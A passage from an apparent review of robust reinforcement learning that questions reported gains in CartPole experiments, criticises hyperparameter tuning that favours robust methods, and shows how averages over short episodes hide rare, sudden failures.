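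The source of the improvement is also uncertain. Raising the radius from 0.2 to 0.6 increased returns by 30 to 160 percent, depending on the test, but enlarging the auxiliary network that estimates the worst case increased them by 40 to 250 percent. A method that solves the robust problem exactly on a table of states had far lower returns at the same radius, perhaps because a table represents CartPole's continuous states poorly.

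The published pseudocode raises another doubt because the term meant to make the update pessimistic is trained towards zero. When that term is zero, the update is the ordinary non-robust one.

Tuning can favour the robust method too. Ghosh and colleagues used a parameter that loosens the worst-case calculation, and they gave it one value for the random-action test and another for the other two tests. In *Distributionally Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (2023), robust methods outperformed ordinary ones when a pendulum's length changed, but the experimenters chose each algorithm's settings by its average reward across the test perturbations. A planner who doesn't know how the real system will differ can't choose a radius that way.

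*Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) instead starts with an acceptable fall in discounted return and builds a set of errors in the observed state that should cause no more than that. In its tests, the measured losses generally stayed within the limits. The method covers sensor errors but not transition errors, and because it uses discounted return, it gives little weight to harm late in an episode.

### Averages over short episodes

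A smooth curve of average returns can hide sudden failures. In CartPole, the return is the number of steps before the pole falls or time runs out. If the pole had a constant 0.2 percent chance of falling at each step, the average return would be 316, and at 1 percent it would be 99. The average declines smoothly as the risk grows, even though each failure happens in a single step.

Rare failures barely affect the average return. Ghosh and colleagues evaluate each setting over 60 episodes, 20 for each of three trained policies. If one episode in a hundred failed immediately, the expected return would fall only from 500 to 495, and more than half the time none of the 60 episodes would include a failure. A fall with probability 0.0001 per step would lower the average by about 12, but over a million steps the same risk would reduce the machine's total reward by 99 percent.

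Searching for the worst case can reveal failures that the average return doesn't show. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests policies on simulated robots while an opponent interferes with their actions. The non-robust baseline had a good average return, but its worst-case return dropped drastically.
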